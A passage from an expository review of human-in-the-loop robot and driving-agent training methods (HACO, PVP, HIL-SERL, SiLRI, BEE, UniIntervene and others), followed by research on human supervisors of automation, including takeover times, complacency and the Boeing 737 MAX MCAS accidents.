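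All of this evidence comes from simulation, with one person supervising each experiment. Li and colleagues repeated the main experiment three times but ran some variants only once, so a single supervisor's skill or mood could have affected the comparisons. The agents also drove cautiously, as the discussion of exploration noted.

HACO's results were less impressive in a second simulator, CARLA. It learned from images for about ten minutes in one town, then succeeded in only 35 percent of drives in another, too few to say it had learned to drive. A reward-trained agent had the same success rate, but it used 500,000 steps of experience to HACO's 8,000 and had far more violations in testing (80.84 against 11.84).

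### Proxy Value Propagation

HACO's ranking term has a technical weakness. Widening the gap between Q(s, aₕ) and Q(s, aₙ) always improves it, so nothing in the term stops the scores from growing. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the scores fixed targets instead. Their method, PVP, trains the supervisor's action toward +1 and the replaced action toward −1 by minimising

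(Q(s, aₕ) − 1)² + (Q(s, aₙ) + 1)².

Multiplying this out gives

2[Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, aₕ)] + Q(s, aₕ)² + Q(s, aₙ)² + 2.

The expression in square brackets is HACO's ranking term. The two squares are new, and they penalise scores that become too large.

Using the +1 and −1 labels as rewards would fail. A reward belongs to an executed action and the state that follows it. The software never observes what would have followed the replaced action, so it cannot give that action a reward of −1. Only the +1 for the supervisor's actions would remain. With γ = 0.99, an agent that provoked a permanent takeover would collect a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while one that drove perfectly alone would collect 0. In a preliminary experiment with such rewards, Peng and colleagues' agent learned nothing useful. A label instead sets an action's score directly, so a longer takeover does not raise that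 score.

PVP then spreads the labels to unlabelled steps with the rule

Q(s, a) = γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions. An action that leads to a state where the supervisor's choice scores 1 gets 0.99, and an action ten steps earlier gets about 0.90. Negative labels do not spread in the same way. If a state has one bad action and one good one, the maximum ignores the bad one, so the rule doesn't teach the agent to avoid the state.

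Without this spreading, the success rate in MetaDrive fell from 0.857 to 0.220. Adding the simulator's reward did not help, and success was 0.755 in the one run reported. The reward may have conflicted with the supervisor's preferences.

PVP has no separate penalty for takeovers and no entropy bonus. Its fixed targets probably help it do without the penalty, because they limit how attractive situations where the person takes over can become. The −1 label also discourages the actions that trigger takeovers, but HACO lowers the scores of such actions too, and it still needed the penalty.

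PVP makes two further changes for practical reasons. As the agent improves, takeovers become rare and its own driving makes up most of the data. Peng and colleagues noticed that agents kept forgetting how to pull away from a standstill, because the demonstration lasted only a moment. PVP therefore draws half of every training batch from takeovers and half from the agent's driving. It also makes the agent always choose its best action, because supervisors found random actions tiring to watch and hard to correct.

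In CARLA, PVP succeeded in 73 percent of drives. The success rate fell to 33 percent when training drew from all the data in proportion, and also when it discarded the agent's own driving. A randomised policy succeeded in 20 percent of drives. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned to drive in 16 minutes, with a person in control for 1,200 of 20,000 steps. A standard reward-trained method needed 300,000 steps to perform similarly.

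### The effect of the control device

Peng and colleagues repeated the MetaDrive experiment with a steering wheel, a gamepad and a keyboard. Each agent trained for 40,000 steps:

| Device | HACO: success rate | PVP: success rate | HACO: steps under human control | PVP: steps under human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel | 0.355 | 0.808 | 53% | 26% |
| Gamepad | 0.000 | 0.920 | 71% | 19% |
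| Keyboard | 0.139 | 0.857 | 48% | 37% |

People tend to push a gamepad's stick as far as it will go. Peng and colleagues argue that HACO's unbounded scores keep reinforcing these extreme actions, and that PVP's fixed targets limit the effect. A steering wheel leads to fewer extreme actions, and HACO did best with it.

HACO's original result was not robust. Li and colleagues had also used a wheel and reached 0.83 after only 30,000 steps, so the device doesn't explain why HACO did so much worse here. The cause could be the different supervisors or the new training settings, such as batches of 128 steps instead of 1,024.

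Peng and colleagues also tested every saved version of each agent and reported the best one. This makes all the success rates somewhat optimistic, but it probably doesn't explain differences as large as those in the table. Five students rated how stressful the methods were to train with, on a scale where 5 means relaxed. PVP scored 4.7 and HACO scored 2.3.

PVP still needs a supervisor who demonstrates good actions and pays attention throughout the session. Two later methods from the same group are meant to make better use of that attention.

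### Agents that ask for help

In HACO and PVP, the supervisor has to watch every step, including those where the agent drives well. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) instead has the agent request help. Earlier methods of this kind trigger a request when several copies of the policy disagree, which can miss situations where help is needed and trigger requests where it isn't. In one example, a car ahead turned suddenly and the copies agreed on the wrong action, so the agent did not request help. In another, the agent requested help on a curve it could already drive.

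The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) instead trains a value function to predict takeovers. It reverses the signs of PVP's labels, giving −1 to the expert's action and +1 to the agent's current action if that action differs too much from the expert's. A Bellman equation spreads these values to other states, which lets the agent ask for help before it makes a mistake. As the agent learns to act like the expert, fewer of its actions receive the +1 label, so it asks less often.

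Training starts with two drives in which the expert watches and intervenes as usual. After that, the agent signals for help when the value function's prediction for the current state is higher than for 95 percent of the states from the agent's own driving. The expert then drives until the agent's proposed actions are close to theirs again. The policy learns by plain imitation, so the value function only determines when the agent signals for help.

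With 2,000 steps of the expert's attention, AIM succeeded in 82 percent of MetaDrive test drives, compared with 62 percent for PVP and 58 percent for Thrifty-DAgger, an earlier method that triggers a request for the expert's help when its uncertainty is high. The expert succeeded in 84 percent. On a road with a few obstacles, AIM triggered requests only near them, while Thrifty-DAgger also triggered requests on empty stretches.

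The comparison with PVP depends on how effort is measured. A PVP supervisor watches all the time, so its 2,000 steps of driving all required attention. AIM's agent drove for 7,700 steps, most of them without anyone watching. Unsupervised driving is efficient in a simulator, but on a real road nobody would be ready to intervene when the agent failed to recognise a danger.

The experts in this study were also neural networks, which can take over instantly. A person who had been doing something else would first need to understand the situation. Cai and colleagues did no experiments with people, so it is unknown how much of the advantage would remain with human experts.

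### Learning from dangers that never happened

If the agent can ask for help, the supervisor doesn't have to watch it as closely between takeovers. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) gets more training data from each takeover by also training on the states the agent would have reached without the correction. This makes up for the shortage of dangerous states in the data, which is greatest when supervisors intervene early.

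During training, Cai and colleagues show the supervisor the agent's predicted path for the next second as a row of dots, updated once a second. The supervisor takes over if the dots lead into an obstacle. The policy then learns to imitate the supervisor's actions in the states the supervisor visited. In the predicted states, it learns to make the supervisor's correction more probable relative to the rejected action. The method uses these predictions, instead of a proxy value, to carry information to states without labels.

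With human supervisors and 10,000 training steps in MetaDrive, the results were:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate in testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HACO | 63% | 0.11 |
| IWR | 52% | 0.23 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 32% | 0.45 |
| PVP | 49% | 0.46 |
| PPL | 29% | 0.76 |

PPL trained in 12 minutes. PVP's lower figure here is consistent with its earlier success rate of over 0.8, which it reached after four times as many steps. The two methods differ mainly in training speed.

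Further experiments with a neural network as the supervisor showed that both parts of the training are necessary. The full method succeeded in 81 percent of drives, compared with 42 percent for imitation alone and 4 percent for preferences alone. When the policy was trained to copy the supervisor's correction in the predicted states, without comparing it with the rejected action, it succeeded in 36 percent. The correction is only a guess at what the person would do in those states, which may be why it works better as a preference than as an action to copy.

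Success rose as Cai and colleagues extended the labels from two predicted steps to four, or 0.4 seconds, and fell when they went much further. The predictions can be crude, since using a simple model that treats all other traffic as stationary reduced success only from 81 to 78 percent. PPL was more sensitive to errors in a simulated task where a robot arm placed a metal ring over a post. There, it outperformed the other methods only while random errors in the predicted states stayed below about an eighth of the size of the states themselves.

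With PPL, people steer less often but still have to watch, and Cai and colleagues did not measure whether the dots made watching easier. The method also assumes that the supervisor always knows the right action, and it was tested only in simulation. By contrast, *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that a version of PVP trained two real robots from scratch in 15 minutes.

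## Takeovers on physical robots

Most of the takeover experiments so far took place in simulators, which can return a car to the start instantly and detect exactly when it has crashed. Training a physical robot is slower because, after each attempt, someone has to put the parts back or program the robot to do it. At ten steps per second, the million steps that SAC needed in MetaDrive would take about 28 hours, not counting these resets. Every attempt also wears the hardware, and an arm that tries random motions while touching something can break it.

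A real robot usually has to work from camera images, with no automatic signal for whether a plug is fully in its socket. The operator also has to react at the robot's speed, because a falling part can't be slowed down the way Saunders and colleagues could slow down an Atari game for their supervisors.

### Learning to assemble a computer

Luo, Xu and colleagues showed in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that takeovers can make trial-and-error learning practical on physical robots. Their system, HIL-SERL, learned tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, usually within 1 to 2.5 hours.

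For each task, the operator first steers the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. These examples train a success detector, a network that uses the camera images to give a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

The operator then watches the robot train and takes over if it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. To take over, the operator uses a SpaceMouse, a small knob they push or twist to move the robot's hand.

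HIL-SERL learns off-policy, meaning its value function Q can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. It keeps one store of demonstrations and corrections, and another of everything that happens during training, including the corrections. Each training batch takes half its steps from each store. Suppose the first store has 3,000 steps and the second has 30,000. A correction is in both stores, so the software draws it 11 times as often as a step the robot took by itself.

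HIL-SERL uses these corrections to estimate which actions lead to success, rather than imitating them as HG-DAgger would, so the robot can become better than its operator. The robot also learns to work quickly, because discounting makes an early reward worth more.

For tasks that involve contact, a separate controller keeps the forces low. It pulls the arm towards its commanded position like a spring, and limits the distance between the commanded and actual positions. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 cm, for example, the arm would push steadily with at most 10 newtons, whatever the policy commanded. The motherboard's parts survived training, and the computer started up after the robot assembled it.

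These are some of the results, from 100 test attempts per task without human help:

| Task | Training (h) | HIL-SERL success | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL time (s) | HG-DAgger time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 100% | 29% | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 100% | 26% | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 | 100% | 95% | 4.2 | 7.2 |
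| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 100% | 41% | 8.8 | 20.3 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 100% | 2% | 7.2 | 9.1 |

The HG-DAgger policies trained for the same number of attempts, with a similar number of takeovers. HIL-SERL also succeeded every time on the other tasks, though 100 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

Early in training, the operator often took over for long stretches. Later, short corrections were enough, and the share of steps under human control eventually fell to zero. With HG-DAgger, that share did not fall consistently. Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly finishing the task for the robot, because this makes the value function overestimate future reward and can make training unstable.

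The corrections were essential for some tasks. When the researchers replaced them with a larger set of 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48 percent for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard. But the robot learned to flip an object in a pan equally well without corrections. In another task, it used a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower. It is impractical for a person to correct that motion partway through, so the robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts.

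All of these tasks take seconds, and each policy starts from scratch. Luo and colleagues did not vary the scenes extensively or test the robots in unstructured surroundings. They are also unsure whether the method would work for much longer tasks.

### Blending during a correction

HIL-SERL gives the operator full control during a takeover, so each correction is only as good as their steering. *BlenDAgger* instead blends the operator's action with the policy's. The robot executes the blended action and later learns to imitate it.

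The policy gets a larger share of control when its command points in the same direction as the operator's, and when the scene resembles its training data. The operator gets a larger share by pushing harder. Suppose the two commands point in the same direction and the software's confidence in the policy is 0.9. If the operator pushes at a fifth of full strength, α settles at 0.84, leaving the policy mostly in control. At full strength, α falls almost to zero. The software calculates α separately for horizontal motion, vertical motion and rotation, and changes it gradually so that the operator can adjust.

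Blending can make the policy's mistakes part of the correction. With experienced operators, α averaged 0.50 during corrections, so the policy supplied about half of a typical command. Even so, in a simulated coffee-making task, training on the blended actions worked better than training on the operator's actions alone. A likely reason is that blending kept the robot closer to behaviour the policy had already learned. The jumps in motion at the start and end of a correction were 57 percent smaller than with HG-DAgger, and the corrected paths were 14 percent closer to the training data.

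Two experienced demonstrators corrected policies on five tasks, in five rounds for each method. The final policies had these success rates without help:

| Task | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a can in a cupboard (real robot) | 40% | 70% |
| Scoop almonds into a bag (real robot) | 15% | 50% |
| Prepare coffee (simulation) | 19% | 27% |
| Put food in a microwave (simulation) | 5% | 12% |
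| Move a lemon to a cabinet (simulation) | about 90% | about 90% |

On the real robot, each policy had only 20 test attempts. BlenDAgger succeeded 14 times against 8 on one task and 10 times against 3 on the other. It was ahead after every round on both tasks, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the demonstrators were two of the paper's authors, and their skill or expectations may have affected the result.

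Fourteen novices also corrected the real robot with both methods. They finished successful attempts sooner with BlenDAgger and spent fewer steps correcting. Their reported workload did not clearly differ between the methods, and they did not rate BlenDAgger as smoother, even though its jumps were smaller.

The novices' corrections improved the policies less than the experts' had. BlenDAgger produced a better policy than HG-DAgger in three of four comparisons. On almond scooping, training on novice data with HG-DAgger reduced the success rate to zero, while training with BlenDAgger improved it. Blending therefore seems to make poor corrections less harmful, but it does not remove the need for a skilled operator.

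### Deciding when to trust a correction

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that leaves the operator in full control but lets the policy depart from the operator's example. In one task, a robot hangs a decorative knot on a hook. People pick up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements vary widely where the task requires precision. Imitation is therefore more useful for picking up the knot than for the precise part of the task.

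Their method, SiLRI, uses the demonstrations and takeovers to estimate the person's average action β(s) in each state, and how much their actions vary, σ(s). The policy then learns to choose actions a that maximise

[Q(s, a) − λ(s) ‖a − β(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s)).

The number λ(s) determines how strongly the policy imitates the person in state s. It rises when the policy's action differs from β(s) by more than a tolerance, and falls toward zero otherwise. The tolerance is larger where the person's actions vary more, so the policy relies more on its own estimate of what works in those states. Imitation gets 75 percent of the weight when λ = 3 and 23 percent when λ = 0.3. As the robot learned to open a cabinet, the average λ quickly rose above 1, then fell and settled around 0.3.

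The paper derives a tolerance proportional to σ², but the software uses 6σ + 0.1, so the proof does not cover the method as tested. The evidence for it comes from experiments on eight tasks, with 20 demonstrations and 40 to 65 minutes of training for each. On four of these tasks, Zhao, Jin and colleagues tested every policy 15 times:

| Method | Close a bin | Push a T-shaped block | Hang the knot | Pick up a spoon |
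| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger | 93% | 53% | 53% | 87% |
| HIL-SERL | 93% | 27% | 0% | 47% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 67% | 100% | 87% |

HG-DAgger learned fastest in the first ten minutes, but its performance on the knot later fell as poor corrections accumulated. When the researchers moved the bin as the gripper approached, HG-DAgger's success rate dropped to 7 percent, while SiLRI's dropped only to 93 percent. Moving the knot affected SiLRI more, reducing its success rate from 100 to 53 percent.

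A skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to push the block into place, and an unskilled one needed 125. SiLRI's results varied less between them than HG-DAgger's did, but two operators are too few to show how SiLRI would work for people in general.

The success detector can be wrong too. If it mistakenly reported success in 1 percent of frames and its errors were independent, it would accept 63 percent of failed 100-frame attempts. In practice errors tend to cluster, but Zhao, Jin and colleagues note that even a detector with 95 percent precision can make many mistakes once training starts. Their operator therefore corrects it with a foot pedal, and the software retrains it.

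SiLRI's written instructions tell the operator to intervene sparingly. The operator completes the task for the robot in the first three to five attempts, then lets it fail. If the robot goes badly wrong twice in the same place, the operator intervenes earlier next time. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. HACO, by contrast, worked better with many short takeovers, perhaps because it has no reward and cannot learn from failed attempts as SiLRI does. Holding back is acceptable with SiLRI because limits on the arm's movement mean that most failures do little damage, whereas the supervisor of a real car cannot let it crash.

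### Correcting a pretrained model

HIL-SERL and SiLRI train a new policy for each task. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the pretrained model π₀.₅, fine-tunes it on 200 to 900 demonstrations per task and then leaves it unchanged. A small network learns to adjust the model's actions, much as a residual copilot adjusts a person's.

BEE refines SiLRI's idea, because people can be consistent in one direction of movement and inconsistent in another at the same moment. A second network predicts how a person would correct the model's proposal and how much that correction would vary in each direction. If âᵢ is the predicted correction in direction i and σᵢ its spread, the deviation of the policy's action a is

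ρ = (1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²,

where D is the number of directions. Training discourages values of ρ above a fixed limit. A deviation of 0.1 counts 16 times as much in a direction with σ = 0.05 as in one with σ = 0.2. The policy therefore stays close to the person's correction where people agree, and has more freedom elsewhere.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues compare BEE with RLT, an earlier method that also trains a small network on top of an unchanged model. When a person intervenes, RLT stores the person's action in place of the model's proposal. The network therefore trains on human proposals that it will not receive after training. BEE stores both the person's action and the model's proposal.

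Each method had 90 attempts per task on a real robot, 20 of which the researchers collected in advance as human corrections. They then tested each policy 60 times. The human share in this table is the percentage of steps that a person controlled during online training.

| Task | Model before training | RLT: success | RLT: human share | BEE: success | BEE: human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
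| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 23% | 100% | 12% |
| Hang up a snack bag | 0% | 22% | 62% | 85% | 17% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 37% | 73% | 85% | 90% | 65% |

BEE did best on every task, but the person still did most of the work while BEE learned to align the cloth. For the charger and the cloth, success covers only the final, precise phase. RLT has no public code, so the researchers wrote their own version. That version reached 97 percent success on the charger task with about three times as much data as BEE, so BEE's main advantage there is faster learning.

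Training a good model to imitate corrections directly can make it worse. The charger model's success rate fell from 90 to 63 percent after it was trained with DAgger. In a separate test, BEE's policies learned better from predicted corrections than from raw ones, especially on the snack bag.

BEE's corrections come from dedicated training sessions, and the finished robot works alone. A robot could also learn from the takeovers people make while it works. *UniIntervene++* describes an earlier system of this kind, Sirius, which treats each takeover both as a label for the right action and as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot. Sirius uses both to reweight the data for the next policy.

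### Automating the operator's work

In all of these systems, someone has to watch the robot throughout training. *UniIntervene* (2026) argues that such training loses more time to slow, unproductive exploration than to catastrophic failures. Its software detects when the estimated value stops improving, looks up a promising state from past takeovers, and steers the robot toward it. A person handles the cases that the software can't resolve.

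This software learns how to intervene before training on the task begins, and then stays fixed. The successor, *UniIntervene++*, instead learns during training which of three controllers to use:

- the robot's own policy;
- trajectory correction, which steers toward a point on a successful demonstration;
- CodePolicy, a program that combines movements such as reaching and gripping, based on estimated object positions.

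The software estimates the value of each option and applies a small penalty for using the second or third. If one of these helpers works well early on, it could keep control and leave the policy no chance to improve. To prevent this, the software regularly makes the policy act alone for a while, and lengthens these periods as the policy improves.

On five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the average results were:

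| Method | Steps under human control | Success without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

The robot still received help during 56 percent of UniIntervene++'s training steps, almost all of it from software. This help decreased as the policy improved. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent, and its success rate rose from zero to 88 percent.

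Much of this depends on CodePolicy. When the researchers removed it in two tasks, UniIntervene++ never succeeded at either. CodePolicy can, for example, reopen the gripper and try again after missing the ring, whereas AutoSERL, a rival method that relies on one demonstration, continued along the demonstrated path without the ring. UniIntervene++ therefore starts with task knowledge that HIL-SERL lacks, so its lower takeover rate isn't entirely due to better decisions about when to intervene.

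The person still provides demonstrations and takes over when the robot becomes unsafe, mostly early in training. The robot trained for 131 minutes to move the ring, and a person controlled it for 0.3 percent of the steps, or about 24 seconds, but someone had to be ready to intervene throughout.

### Comparing the systems

The main figures for tasks on real robots look comparable at first:

| System | Training per task | Steps under human control | Success without help |
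| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIL-SERL | 1 to 6 hours | fell to 0% by the end | 100% |
| BlenDAgger | 75 corrected attempts | no overall share reported | 50–70% |
| SiLRI | 40 to 65 minutes | no overall share reported | 67–100% |
| BEE | 90 attempts | 12–65% | 85–100% |
| UniIntervene++ | 29 to 131 minutes | 0–2.6% | 85–97% |

HIL-SERL's takeover rate of zero is from the end of training, while the rates for BEE and UniIntervene++ cover all of online training. An operator could steer for half of a session and the rate could still fall to zero by the end. None of the rates includes the time spent watching, resetting the task or recording demonstrations, so they don't measure how many minutes of human work each system needs. BlenDAgger and BEE report the length of training in attempts, not time, so session lengths are also hard to compare.

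The success rates depend just as much on the test. HIL-SERL succeeded every time in Luo and colleagues' experiments and in 84 percent of attempts in the *UniIntervene++* experiments. Its success rate ranged from zero to 93 percent in the four tests by Zhao, Jin and colleagues, who gave the robot much more to explore. They let objects move by up to 30 cm, compared with typically less than 10 cm in earlier experiments, and did not restrict the hand's rotation. They also stopped training after about an hour.

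Zhao, Yan and colleagues found that both HIL-SERL and SiLRI failed completely on the snack bag and on a simulated task. The operator had to control the robot more than 90 percent of the time. These tasks last up to a minute, and both methods had to learn them from a few dozen attempts without a pretrained policy, while BEE started with a model already trained on hundreds of demonstrations. The result is a good reason to use a pretrained model when robot time is short, but it provides little evidence about which method uses corrections better.

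A fairer comparison gives every method the same robot, tasks and starting data. *ReF-HIL* (2026) does this with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI, using 20 demonstrations for each of five real tasks. It measures success without help, human intervention and speed.

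## How operators perform and what they prefer

Most of the training methods so far, like cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision, depend on a person to watch the machine and take over at the right moment. The person has to notice the problem, understand that the machine will not solve it, and act in time. Experiments with drivers show that any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

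### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars put each of 106 Volvo employees in a car that drove itself around a test track behind another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around an object in the lane, either a filled garbage bag or a car-shaped balloon. The driver then had about three seconds to avoid the object.

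In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise the car, which automatically braked for an object. More than a third looked away from the road for over 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. The researchers told drivers about the car's limitations in advance, and 60 of the 76 drivers got half an hour of training that included obstacles the car would not detect. Drivers who looked away for too long got reminders. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28 percent) hit the object.

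The reminders did improve attention. Shortly before the object appeared, drivers looked at the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment. The five drivers who crashed in the second experiment all looked straight ahead for the last five seconds. Drivers who crashed typically said they had expected the car to brake or steer, or had realized too late that it would not.

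Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not clearly help either. Of the 30 drivers with this requirement, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who had the same training without it. These figures alone are too small to show whether the requirement affected crashes. The 95 percent confidence interval for its effect runs from a crash rate about 16 percentage points lower to one 29 points higher. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues analysed the videos of all 76 drivers and found that the requirement did not lead to earlier reactions.

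Pipkorn and colleagues also found that the drivers who crashed all reported high trust in the car. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 6.2 among those who crashed and 3.8 among the others. But drivers gave these ratings after the event, so some may have reported high trust to explain why they did nothing.

The crash rate on public roads could be very different, because the drivers knew they were in a study, two test leaders rode with them, and some drivers said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. But the study shows that a system can confirm that a driver is looking at the road without detecting whether the driver intends to act.

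### How long a takeover takes

Many automated cars ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Researchers usually measure takeover time from this request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. A meta-analysis led by Zhang (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, most of them in simulators. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation reflects differences between experimental conditions, not between drivers.

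Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers were 1.00 second faster the second time they took over, so an experiment with repeated takeovers may underestimate how long a surprised driver needs. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, although few studies made this comparison.

People also take longer to resume control when there is no urgency. For *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over in ordinary motorway driving, sometimes while reading a newspaper. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Reading made them slower and their times more variable.

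The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. A 3-second warning would be too short for about 38 percent of drivers, and a 6-second warning for about 7 percent. Giving 99 percent of drivers enough time would require a warning of about 10 seconds.

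Drivers also need time to regain control of the car after they touch the controls. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The time to regain control varied much more, reaching 21.2 seconds in one case. The two steps together took about 7 seconds on average, during which a car at 70 km/h travels about 136 m.

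Some real cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two vehicles requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane. Drivers of such cars have to detect the problem without waiting for the request.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint conclude that takeover results improve as drivers get more warning, but worsen if it comes unnecessarily early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. The prediction would have to account for differences between people as well as situations. In the experiment in *Highly automated driving*, for example, working memory predicted a successful takeover better than driving experience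 did.

These delays also matter when a person supervises a learning agent. At ten steps per second, the agent takes about 27 actions during an average delay of 2.72 seconds, so HACO has to allow for late takeovers.

### Complacency, mode confusion and lost practice

Automation complacency means that people monitor a machine less because it has worked well so far. A more reliable machine can therefore have a less attentive supervisor. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in the Phoenix area struck and killed a pedestrian crossing the street. According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, the backup driver was watching television on her phone. Most of the Volvo drivers, by contrast, were watching the road but misjudged what the car would do.

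Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which functions the machine is controlling. In 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just before the runway in San Francisco, and three people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilot had unintentionally put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled the plane's speed. The crew assumed it still did, and the plane slowed to about 103 knots, 34 below the target. The automation had not malfunctioned, but the NTSB partly blamed its complexity and how Boeing's manuals and the airline's training explained it.

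A person who rarely does a task by hand may also lose the skill to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Even pilots who seldom practised could still control the plane and read its instruments well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. The study did not follow pilots over time, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost.

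The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a common remedy from aviation, having pilots occasionally fly by hand. The simulator results suggest that pilots should also practise navigating and diagnosing faults without automation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly counteracted their pilots. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS followed a fixed rule, not a learned policy, and relied on one sensor at a time although the plane had two.

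On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, this sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on the control column. The switch stopped MCAS, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released it. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

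More reliable sensor data would have prevented this accident, but MCAS also had too much authority. It could act again after every correction, and its movements could add up to more than the pilots could counteract by pulling on the column. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer, but it did not stop MCAS.

The pilots also lacked information. Boeing had not described MCAS in their manuals, and the faulty sensor set off several other warnings at the same time. The day before the crash, another crew had the same problem on the same plane. They switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and landed safely, but did not mention this step in their maintenance report.

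In a 2019 safety recommendation, the NTSB criticized the assumptions behind Boeing's tests. Boeing had simulated the unwanted stabilizer movement, but not the sensor failure and the other warnings it would cause. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the safety assessment assumed pilots would react within four seconds, but one Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten in a simulator.

Pilots' knowledge of MCAS was not enough to prevent a second accident. In March 2019, a faulty sensor activated it on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but at high speed they could not move the stabilizer by hand. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

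The redesign that US regulators approved in 2020 dealt with all three problems. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push harder than the pilots can counteract with the column. Pilots also receive training on it.

Accidents like these raise the question of who is responsible. The Straits Times column cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that people assigning blame should consider whether the driver was able to respond, because long periods of supervision make responding harder.

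### Performance and the sense of agency

The sense of agency is the operator's feeling of causing what the system does. Assistance can weaken it because a copilot improves the result by changing the person's commands, so what happens no longer matches what the person did. Assistance that comes too early can also weaken it. Cimolino and Graham describe a device that helps people catch a falling ruler by stimulating the muscles that close the hand. If it acts before the person has noticed that the ruler is falling, they may not feel in control. Kasahara and colleagues therefore delayed the stimulation, giving up some speed so that people would still feel they had caught the ruler themselves.

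In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2017) let 17 people, including 4 with spinal cord injuries, adjust how much a robot arm helped them. Some chose to keep more control even though they would have performed better with more help. The man with quadriplegia who tested *SAPS* also preferred manual control, although he was faster with assistance.

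Other studies found that people wanted more help. Participants in Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment preferred hindsight optimization to blending, although they felt less in control. In the grasping experiment, however, they tended to prefer blending even though it was slower. Task difficulty is one likely explanation, and Dragan and Srinivasa's eight-person experiment also suggests this. People can already get the result they want on an easy task, so help mainly takes away control, but on a hard task they may have little control over the result without help.

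This suggests that control over the movement and control over the result are different. Someone might feel that a robot arm is not following the joystick exactly and still feel in control because the cup ends up where they wanted it. Researchers cannot distinguish the two if they ask only "Did you feel in control?"

### Measuring workload, trust and agency

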